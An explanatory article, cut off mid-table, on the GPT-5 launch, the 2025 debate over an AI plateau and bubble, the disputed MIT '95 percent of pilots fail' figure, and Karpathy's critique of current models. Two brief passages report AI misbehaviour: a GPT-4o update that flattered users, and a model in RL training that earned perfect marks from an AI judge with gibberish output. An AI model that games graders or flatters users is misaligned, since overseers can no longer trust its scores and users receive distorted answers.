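# The GPT-5 launch and the 2025 debate over an AI bubble and a plateau

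## The GPT-5 launch and the claim that progress had stalled

GPT-5 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 as the successor to GPT-4 and the new default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Its cool reception started a debate that lasted through the autumn about whether AI progress was slowing and whether investment in AI would ever earn a return. Later in August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that investors were overexcited, and a report on failed company trials of AI added to the doubts. By November, two well-known researchers had described at length what current models lacked.

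People in this debate often conflated three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first was that AI had reached a plateau, a lasting slowdown in how fast the best models gain abilities. The second was that companies buying AI tools were getting little or no return from them. The third was that AI was in a bubble, meaning that prices or investment were well above what later earnings would justify, whether or not the technology worked. Models can keep improving while firms struggle to fit them into their work, and shares in a useful, improving technology can still cost too much. A plateau would hurt any share price that assumes better models to come, but that argument first requires evidence of a plateau. The launch of GPT-5 bears directly on the plateau claim and only indirectly on the other two.

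### GPT-4 and the long wait

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict a vast body of text and picks up grammar, facts and some ability to solve problems. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. By 2025 the most important part of post-training was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power ("compute"), more data and larger networks.

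Faith in scaling goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. It found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in training compute. Error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces the error by about a tenth. The formula does not predict how useful a model with a given error will be. But GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023 each used around a hundred times the training compute of the model before, and each could plainly do things the previous one could not. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-3.5 had been little more than a proof of concept, whereas Duolingo, Morgan Stanley and Microsoft were soon building GPT-4 into products. Leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly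 of existential risk shortly after GPT-4's release.

Nearly two and a half years passed between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. In his August 2025 New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recounts that Altman told employees in spring 2024 that the next major model, code-named Orion, would be significantly better than GPT-4. By that autumn, the results had disappointed the company. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the modest name GPT-4.5, and hopes for a major improvement shifted to GPT-5.

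Altman did nothing to lower expectations for GPT-5. Before the launch he posted an image of the Death Star from a Star Wars film. On the livestream he likened GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o (the 2024 version of GPT-4) to a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". The psychologist Gary Marcus, perhaps the best-known critic of language models, transcribed the remark in *GPT-5*, an essay he published two days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

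### The launch and the user revolt

At least two graphs in the livestream had bars that did not match the numbers on them, as Marcus quickly pointed out in *GPT-5 hot take*. The errors did not change the scores shown, but they were embarrassing because the company was presenting its product as an expert in everything.

Users soon found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model for most questions with a slower one, "GPT-5 thinking", for harder ones. Software called a router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported for Fortune that Altman wanted to get rid of the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess". The complaint was fair, since many people had simply stayed on the default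 GPT-4o and missed a year of advances, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. But routing made answers less predictable, and for a while the router did not work properly. OpenAI later said that it had fixed the fault.

The same update removed GPT-4o, o3 and six other models from ChatGPT without advance notice, although outside developers who paid for direct access kept them. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some people had lost a working routine, and others something closer to a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. About 3,000 people signed a petition to bring back an older model.

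On 8 August, one day after the launch, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again and turn on a setting that showed other older models, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal. He conceded that the sudden withdrawal had been a mistake.

Most of this anger is not evidence about GPT-5's ability. One Reddit user whom Willison quotes accepted that GPT-5 was built for harder reasoning and coding but objected that "not all of us need a pro coding model". This user missed emotional nuance and role-play. OpenAI had deliberately changed the personality after an earlier update led GPT-4o to flatter users. In tests designed to draw out flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent, and OpenAI acknowledged that reducing flattery can make users somewhat less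 satisfied.

The router complaints are harder to classify. Anyone who asked a difficult question and got the fast model saw a worse answer than GPT-5 could produce and naturally judged GPT-5 by it, so first impressions were probably too low. OpenAI's published comparisons used the highest reasoning setting, which the company described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Those scores were probably better than what most people were getting.

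Some of the disappointment was about the model's ability. William Falcon, the founder of the AI platform Lightning AI, told Goldman that "four to five was not noticeably better." In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford collected the opinions of testers with good track records and found a consensus that the model was an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no real gain in mathematical work.

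### The plateau reading

Marcus had argued since 2022 that scaling alone would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Newport defines as performance at or above the human level on a wide variety of tasks. GPT-5 seemed to him to settle the matter. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each struck people as a radical advance, while GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the month before. More important to his argument, GPT-5 still lost track of the rules of chess, got the parts of objects wrong in images and made up facts. Marcus summed up the state of the field as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others."

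Marcus argues that neural networks do badly on problems unlike those in their training data, a difficulty he calls distribution shift, and that scaling has not fixed this. As new evidence he cited an Arizona State University study, which concluded that the step-by-step reasoning of language models breaks down outside the training distribution. However, the researchers trained their own models from scratch in a controlled setting, so extending the result to GPT-5 is an inference. Marcus's thesis is also more about the kind of progress than its speed. He allowed that GPT-5 might be a moderate quantitative improvement, and his list of persistent failures does not imply that the best models had stopped gaining abilities.

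Newport came closer to asserting a plateau. In his account, pre-training drove the great leaps up to GPT-4, but Orion then showed its diminishing returns, and the companies turned to post-training because they had few other options. He compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. The recent gains felt narrow to him, "more like the targeted improvements you’d expect from a software update". He also quotes Marcus's remark that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 a lot more useful than those of 2024, whatever the benchmarks showed. He was blunter in a radio interview that NSPR (2025) carried on 23 August, arguing that progress "fell off that curve" and flattened out at some point after GPT-4's release.

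The first half of this history is well supported. Orion was a smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst who believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. The remark about the curve is less well supported. Newport describes the scaling law as an aggressive curve resembling a hockey stick, but a power law with such a small exponent gives diminishing returns from the start. A model falls off the curve only if its prediction error is higher than the law predicts for its compute, and Newport reports no such measurement, only a judgement that models improved less in ways people could feel.

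He also moves from stalled models to the size of the AI market, which two of his interviewees put at around fifty billion dollars, and then to the gap between the technology companies' capital spending and their AI revenue. These arguments about returns and a bubble may be good, but they would be equally good if models were improving fast, so they don't support the claim in his title. This mix of arguments about progress and money still spread widely. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus counted over 163,000 views for his own essay and was delighted that The New Yorker agreed with him.

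### GPT-5 beside o3 and its rivals

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) compares GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI's main reasoning model since April 2025, and GPT-4.1, which was released the same month and answers without a long chain of reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 46.4 | 88.9 | 94.6 |
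| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics, with a coding tool | – | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 66.3 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 54.6 | 69.1 | 74.9 |
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service with software tools | 34.0 | 58.2 | 96.7 |
| τ²-bench airline | The same, for an airline | 56.0 | 64.8 | 62.6 |
| FActScore | Rate of false statements (lower is better) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 2.8 |

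Several of GPT-5's gains over o3 were only a few points, and it did slightly worse on the airline test. The large differences were in tool use and factual accuracy. On FActScore, o3 had been much less reliable than the simpler GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 beat them both. These improvements matter a good deal to people who want a model to carry out a long job unattended, but someone testing GPT-5 with a riddle on launch night would hardly notice them.

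OpenAI ran these tests itself, and its lead over rivals was so small that minor testing choices could decide it. On SWE-bench Verified, *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 74.5 percent, 0.4 points behind GPT-5. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its equipment. Counting those as failures would lower GPT-5's score to about 71.5 percent.

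GPT-5 scored about 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to reward reasoning over memory, while Grok 4 scored 16 percent. It also trailed on the easier ARC-AGI-1, by 65.7 percent to 68, though at about half the cost per task, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a profile of the model, ranks it first of the 136 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release, with 150 points to Grok 4's 147 on an index that combines many tests. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, also ranked GPT-5 first, but said the increase over o3 did not compare with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus's "barely better" was a fair description of how GPT-5 compared with its competitors.

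### How long a task GPT-5 could finish

Benchmark percentages are awkward for judging speed, because a test that is too easy or too hard hides progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, uses task length instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group has skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times. AI agents then make several attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write it as

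P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. At t = h the chance of success is one half. The time horizon is therefore the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It does not describe how long the model itself can keep working, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

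In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the confidence interval under the 2025 method as 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes. For an 80 percent success rate, the horizon falls to 26 minutes. GPT-5's chance of success also varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed at another third.

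METR's work also partly supports the sceptics. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is not true of most jobs. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR observed that agents able to solve hard, hour-long coding problems had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Marcus and Newport complained of much the same unevenness. It is a reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of general competence, but it does not change the trend on METR's own tasks.

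### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

Newport's history suggests that if scaling had stopped working, a much larger model would have been hardly better than its predecessor. GPT-5 did not test this, because its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would make it the first GPT model whose final training run used less compute than its predecessor's.

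Epoch's explanation is that an extra dollar improved a model more when spent on post-training than on pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to use RL to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first. The new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and keep the same performance, according to a rough estimate from limited data. In Epoch's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

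According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked time. RL on a big model is slow and needs many experiments, good training tasks were scarce, and it faced pressure from competitors, so OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's overall spending on research compute still rose, from $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025, with much of that going to experiments.

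The modest step from o3 to GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about what another hundredfold increase in training would achieve, because nobody had tried one. GPT-4.5 was a better test of bigger pre-training, and its result supports Newport. The plateau camp could also have made more of a concern in Epoch's analysis. Post-training compute had been growing very fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, which was affordable only because it had started so small. Epoch thought this pace could not last much more than a year. If RL had provided only a one-time gain, a slowdown might still have been coming in August 2025. Epoch itself expected developers to return to larger training runs once that gain was exhausted.

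### Small steps and a long climb

How big a step GPT-5 was depends on which earlier model it is compared with. METR's 2025 method gave the original GPT-4 a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, o3 94 minutes and GPT-5 138 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times GPT-4's but only one and a half times o3's. Epoch AI compared scores on the prominent benchmarks of each period and found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The method is crude, as Epoch says, because each period's benchmarks are the ones on which its models had room to improve. Still, the result casts doubt on Falcon's "four to five" remark.

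The way the gains reached the public had changed. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After that the lead changed hands 17 times, and a typical leader held it for seven weeks. OpenAI had already released the period's largest single novelty, reasoning, in o1 and then in o3, under names that meant nothing to most people. People who followed every release compared GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old, and saw a small step. The step was larger for people who had stayed on GPT-4o, but many of them first noticed the loss of its familiar tone. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a small step from GPT-4 would not mean progress had stalled. That reasoning is right, although by METR's figures the step was not small.

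The step from o3 to GPT-5 was about as large as METR's long-run trend predicts. Since 2019, the time horizon has doubled about every 196 days. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, so the trend predicts growth from 94 minutes to about 140, and METR measured 138. If progress had slowed to half its usual speed, the prediction would have been about 115 minutes, which is also well within METR's interval. A single release so soon after o3 therefore could not show whether progress had slowed that much. The release did discredit the claim of PhD-level expertise in anything, and it was fair evidence that OpenAI had no leap on the scale of GPT-4 ready to sell.

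Only later models could show whether the slowdown was real and lasting. Using the same method, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 289 minutes, though with a very wide interval. That was more than double GPT-5's figure, less than four months after GPT-5's release. By then METR estimated the doubling time since the start of 2024 at 109 days, well below the long-run average. GPT-5 has since fallen to 71st of 242 models on the Epoch AI index it led at its release.

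## Altman's bubble remarks and the claim that 95 percent of company pilots failed

On Thursday 14 August 2025, a week after the GPT-5 launch, Sam Altman had dinner with a group of reporters and conceded that OpenAI had botched parts of the rollout (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, Fortune). In *Sam Altman says 'yes,' AI is in a bubble*, Roth reported for The Verge that Altman thought investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, much as they had been in the 1990s about the internet, which really did matter. He said it was "insane" that startups with "three people and an idea" were raising money at such high valuations. He predicted that someone would lose "a phenomenal amount of money" and many others would make it, but he expected the economy as a whole to come out well ahead. He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very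 long time and told the reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

These statements contradict each other only if "bubble" means that the technology doesn't work. A company that will earn its owners $100 is overpriced at $300, even if its product is good. Most AI startups could also fail while a few survivors and their customers gain more than everyone else loses. Someone who believes this and expects to run one of the survivors has good reason to keep building.

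Altman's statements could be consistent and still wrong, and the data-centre plan required a lot of faith. OpenAI had only just taken in $1 billion in a single month for the first time (Kahn, 2025, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*). At that rate, one trillion dollars was more than eighty years of revenue. Altman answered that demand exceeded supply, and that OpenAI had models better than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. He was also not a neutral observer. Ars Technica's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?* pointed out that OpenAI was then negotiating a sale of existing shares that valued it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion some months earlier. The new valuation was around forty times its annual revenue. Altman's phrase "investors as a whole" ought to include the buyers of those shares, though his example of excess was other people's tiny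 startups.

Several people in finance had already made the same distinction between a technology and its price. *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio as saying that some investors were confusing a world-changing technology "with the investments being successful". Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued relative to fundamentals than their counterparts at the height of the dot-com boom. But Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush thought the market resembled 1996 more than 1999, with years of growth still to come. In September, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said on a podcast that AI would transform the economy and was also in a bubble (Fortune, 2025).

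### The sell-off of 19 August

On Monday 18 August, Fortune published a newsletter by Estrada (2025), *MIT report*, under a headline announcing that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. A pilot is a limited trial of a tool before full use. The next day the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 1.4 percent, its biggest one-day drop in three weeks. *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (Nusca, 2025) lists falls of 3.5 percent for the chipmaker Nvidia and 9.4 percent for the software company Palantir. The S&P 500 lost only 0.7 percent. The selling spread to Asia, where the Japanese investor SoftBank fell by more than 7 percent and the chip manufacturer TSMC by 4.2 percent (Nolan, 2025, *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*).

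Nolan and Nusca both connected the falls to the MIT report and to Altman, though Nusca allowed that it might just be a small correction. AP's *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking* (2025) more cautiously cited a strategist at the bank UBS who considered the report one possible contributor, and suggested that a larger factor may have been that AI shares had risen too far, too fast. Nvidia had gained 35.5 percent that year before the sell-off began, and Palantir had more than doubled. By AP's account the S&P 500 was heading for its fourth straight loss on Wednesday, so the losing streak had started on Friday, before Estrada's story appeared. Altman's remarks could have had some effect given the timing, but nobody produced evidence that distinguished it from ordinary profit-taking.

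Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. He objected that Altman had been talking about privately held startups, not the public companies whose shares fell. That is true of Altman's remark about "insane" valuations, but less true of his reference to "investors as a whole", which most people would take to include Nvidia shareholders.

### Five successes from twenty pilots

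The headline was based on *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group connected with the MIT Media Lab. The group was developing standards to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, work together over the internet. The report described its findings as preliminary. Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

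The report's summary claims that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" on $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, read the report several times that week and could not work out where the 95 percent figure came from. According to *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, the closest match he could find was a figure of 5 percent for the successful implementation of custom or task-specific tools, meaning AI systems that a company builds or buys for one job.

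Rob Wiblin, of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, examined the 95 percent figure in an April 2026 critique. Out of every 100 organisations, 60 had investigated a task-specific tool, 20 had run a pilot and 5 had successfully put a tool into use, so a quarter of the pilots succeeded. The 95 percent "failure rate" includes the 80 organisations that never ran a pilot as well as the 15 whose pilots did not succeed.

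As Raynovich complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, the chart does not show what each percentage is a percentage of. If the 5 percent referred only to firms that ran pilots, the successes would make up 1 percent of all organisations, or about half a firm out of the 52 in the interviews. Wiblin's reading makes much more sense, at least if the figure comes from the interviews alone, as he infers.

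If that inference is right, the 5 percent represents two or three firms. If it was three, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from roughly 2 to 16 percent. The corrected success rate is even less certain. About ten of the 52 firms would have run pilots, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 11 and 60 percent. Both intervals assume a random sample, but these companies had agreed to talk about their AI projects. The correct reading of the chart is that a quarter of pilots succeeded, but that is not a reliable estimate of the success rate across the economy.

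The report's definition of success makes "zero return" even harder to defend. A tool counted as a success only if it had "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact", so one that saved a modest amount of money could still fail, as could one that broke even. Wiblin adds that the effect had to appear within six months, although the wording Werbach quotes contains no deadline. A note on the report's limitations describes its figures as "directionally accurate", which Werbach found baffling for such a specific claim.

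Other numbers in the report do not fit a 95 percent failure rate. Estrada writes that AI tools bought from specialised vendors succeeded about 67 percent of the time and that tools built in-house succeeded a third as often, or about 22 percent of the time. Any mix of bought and in-house tools would therefore have had an overall success rate of at least 22 percent, unless "success" meant something different in that comparison.

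The figure also leaves out the most common use of AI at work. By Raynovich's reading of the same chart, 80 percent of companies had investigated general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, and 40 percent had successfully implemented them. Staff at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. Challapally and colleagues gave these tools little weight because they mainly improved individual productivity, not a company's profit and loss. Wiblin replied that a competently managed firm should be able to turn more productive staff into more sales or lower costs. He is right in principle, but later surveys suggest many firms had not done so.

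### The authors and their critics

Challapally and colleagues blamed a "learning gap" rather than the quality of the models. Tools did not retain feedback or adapt to a company's way of working, and companies did not know how to fit them in. The first problem resembles a lack of what researchers call continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training, which came up in the interviews with Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever that autumn. Taken at face value, the report was a claim about returns in early 2025. It did not measure how fast models were improving, so it did not address whether progress had reached a plateau, although people cited it as evidence of one.

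As a remedy, the report recommended agentic systems that learn and remember, and it named NANDA's own framework as one of the best ways forward. According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on agent technology: an MIT professor and a postdoctoral researcher on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager on agents, and a startup founder on commercial agent systems. He found no disclosure of these interests, only a statement that the views were the authors' own. Kahn had also noted the incentive, but saw no indication that NANDA had skewed its results. The report's notes name one reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, who is also one of the four authors.

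This was hard to check in August because the link to the report led to a form asking for personal details. Werbach filled it in, received nothing, and eventually found a copy of the report in someone else's LinkedIn post. Estrada's story gave the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report. Kahn repeated Estrada's figures three days later, and Wiblin says Fortune never corrected them.

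Werbach called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's executive director of media relations, confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part in the work but described the report as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work". The two MIT authors did not answer written questions about their methods.

### What larger surveys found

Werbach himself pointed out that a bad study finding weak returns does not show that returns were strong. The strongest sceptical case does not depend on the 95 percent figure. Even by Wiblin's count, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 80 percent of companies had not tried a task-specific tool and so had earned nothing from one. Kahn cites two other surveys that also found many pilots failing but did not upset the stock market. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 88 percent of AI pilots failed to reach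 production, and in a 2025 survey by S&P Global, companies abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots.

The best support for the sceptics is the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries conducted in May and June 2026. Only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. In both years, about 6 percent of respondents were from organisations McKinsey classes as high performers, meaning that AI accounts for at least 5 percent of operating profit and the respondent calls its effect significant. This much larger survey therefore also found that big financial effects were rare, but it does not support "zero return" for everyone else.

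The share of respondents seeing any effect on profit did not change between the two surveys, which is more striking than the level of the share. Over the same period, the best models became much more capable, as the rise in METR's time horizons showed, and the share of respondents reporting that AI was scaling across their enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent. This is some of the clearest evidence that returns can stay flat while capabilities grow quickly. However, McKinsey's figure counts respondents, not dollars, so the gains at the 37 percent who reported an effect may have grown without changing it.

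In a Wharton survey, *Accountable Acceleration*, Korst and Puntoni (2025) questioned about 800 senior decision makers at large American companies in June and July 2025. Roughly three in four reported a positive return on generative AI. The writer Alberto Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasted this result with the NANDA headline and asked whether the technology was failing catastrophically or succeeding spectacularly.

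| | NANDA | Wharton | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | January–June 2025 | June–July 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Who answered | 52 organisations interviewed, 153 leaders surveyed | About 800 decision makers at large US firms | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries |
| What counted | Marked, sustained effect of a task-specific tool | Positive return on investment | Any contribution to operating profit |
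| Share reporting it | 5% | About 75% | 37% |

Some of the disagreement between Wharton and McKinsey comes from what they asked. A manager can fairly report a positive return if a $30 subscription saves an employee several hours a month, even if the saving doesn't show up in the company's accounts. Wharton's sample was also limited to American firms with more than 1,000 employees. In that sample, 81 percent of respondents at vice president level or above believed the return was positive, compared with 69 percent of middle managers. Senior people may see more of the accounts, or they may judge projects they approved more favorably. Korst and Puntoni found that 72 percent of leaders tracked returns formally, which is reassuring, but the survey recorded opinions, not audited results.

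In McKinsey's survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, more than double the share who saw an effect on company profit. This gap may exist because saved time adds to profit only if the firm sells more or spends less as a result. Only 14 percent of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, whereas 32 percent in the previous survey had expected a reduction. Competition may also push firms to pass savings on to customers, a benefit that profit figures don't capture. Running AI adds costs too, and one in five respondents said these were limiting their use of it, though most expected to increase their spending.

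This evidence partly supports the claim that companies were earning little profit from AI, but it contradicts the idea that almost nobody benefited.

### Revenue, profits and the price of AI shares

The companies selling AI have grown much faster than their customers' profits from it. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2025 was about $12 billion. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

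These results are evidence that Nvidia was not badly overpriced when investors sold it on 19 August 2025. The company had recently become the first to reach a market value of $4 trillion. At its latest quarterly rate, it would earn about $261 billion a year, so someone who bought at that value paid roughly fifteen times current annual earnings, which is not a bubble price if the earnings last.

Whether Nvidia's sales last depends on its customers, and the revenue figures are weaker evidence on this than they seem. About 93 percent of Nvidia's sales came from data centres. The companies building them have to earn back what they paid Nvidia over the following years, and some may have borrowed the money. If they have overbuilt, Nvidia's sales will look excellent until the orders stop. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic also does not show whether they can cover the cost of training and running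 their models, let alone justify data centres costing trillions. Todd's count shows that demand for AI was real and growing faster than most forecasters had expected, but not that every dollar of investment will pay off.

Fast technical progress does not rule out a bubble, because share prices reflect expected profit. If investors price a company on the assumption that its revenue will grow tenfold in five years and it grows fivefold, they may lose money even though the company has done extremely well. Progress can even make it harder to earn a return. Since GPT-4, the leading developer has changed so often that each has little time to recover the cost of a model before a rival offers something better or cheaper. This competition benefits customers at the expense of investors in the overtaken company. A fall in AI share prices would therefore be poor evidence that models had stopped improving,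 although it could slow later progress by cutting off funding for new data centres.

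## Karpathy and Sutskever on what current models lack

Challapally and colleagues had blamed failed pilots on AI tools that did not learn on the job. That autumn, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever made a related complaint in much more depth on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist. They argued that models lacked abilities every human worker has, and that supplying them would take years. Many people took the interviews as confirmation from insiders of a plateau, although both men expected models to keep improving.

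### Karpathy's missing intern

Karpathy had heard people call 2025 the year of agents. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still a decade away*, published on 17 October 2025, he said "the decade of agents" was more accurate. The disagreement is partly about what "agent" means. As Willison noted the next day, Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern you would hire, not the coding tools already on sale. Karpathy used those tools daily and found them impressive, but he would not have hired them because they weren't intelligent enough, could not operate a computer properly and forgot whatever he told them.

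Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on intuition rather than calculation. In about fifteen years in the field, he had seen many forecasts fail, and he thought the remaining problems were solvable but hard. Averaging this out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me".

One of the missing abilities was continual learning. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what Karpathy calls a hazy recollection of its training text. Its context window, the text available to it while it works, is more like a person's working memory. Patel calculated that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 store about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, while the model keeps 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. But the context disappears when the session ends, and the next session starts from the same weights. People seem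 to distil the day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and Karpathy saw no equivalent in models.

Patel suggested that the ability might emerge if developers trained models across many sessions, as the ability to learn from examples in the context had emerged from pre-training. Karpathy was not persuaded. A more direct fix would be to have the model write reflections on its experience and then train it on them, but a model's outputs vary too little. Ten reflections on the same book chapter each look fine alone but are very similar, and a model trained on too much of this material gets worse.

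Karpathy's second reason came from nanochat, which he had just spent a little over a month writing. It is about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. The code ran on eight graphics chips, which have to combine their results during training. Programmers usually leave this to a standard component, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the coding agents he used kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added error checks he didn't want and called outdated functions. He found autocomplete more useful. Agents did help with routine code and with a translation into Rust, a language he knew less well, where he could check the result against a working original and tests.

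This was one programmer's experience with a deliberately unusual project, but Karpathy was well placed to judge it. He concluded that if models were poor at "code that has never been written before", they would be slow to automate AI research, which consists largely of such code. This was one reason his timeline was longer than those of people who expected AI to speed up its own development.

His third complaint concerned reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three of them reach the right answer. RL then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, wrong turns included. In its simplest form, the training software changes the weights θ in proportion to

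R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to step aₜ in situation sₜ, ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability, and R is the final score. The same R multiplies every step. Karpathy described this as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single number. With enough attempts, useless steps turn up in failures as well as successes and their effects tend to cancel out, so his objection is mainly that RL wastes effort. He said himself that earlier methods, which only imitated people, were much worse.

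Grading each step separately would waste less, but someone has to assign the grades. Developers have tried using another language model as the judge. In one case Karpathy described, the model in training suddenly got perfect marks for solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but there are always others that will fool it. Karpathy thought the field needed perhaps three to five more major improvements in its algorithms.

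### The march of nines and 2 percent growth

Karpathy had learned from self-driving cars to distrust demonstrations. In about 2014, a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and more than a decade later he still considered the job unfinished. He called the reason a "march of nines". Getting a system to work 90 percent of the time is the first nine, and each further nine takes as much work as the last but removes fewer failures. In his five years at Tesla, his team achieved two or three nines.

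| Success rate per step | Failures in 1,000 steps | Units of work so far | Chance of 100 steps without a failure |
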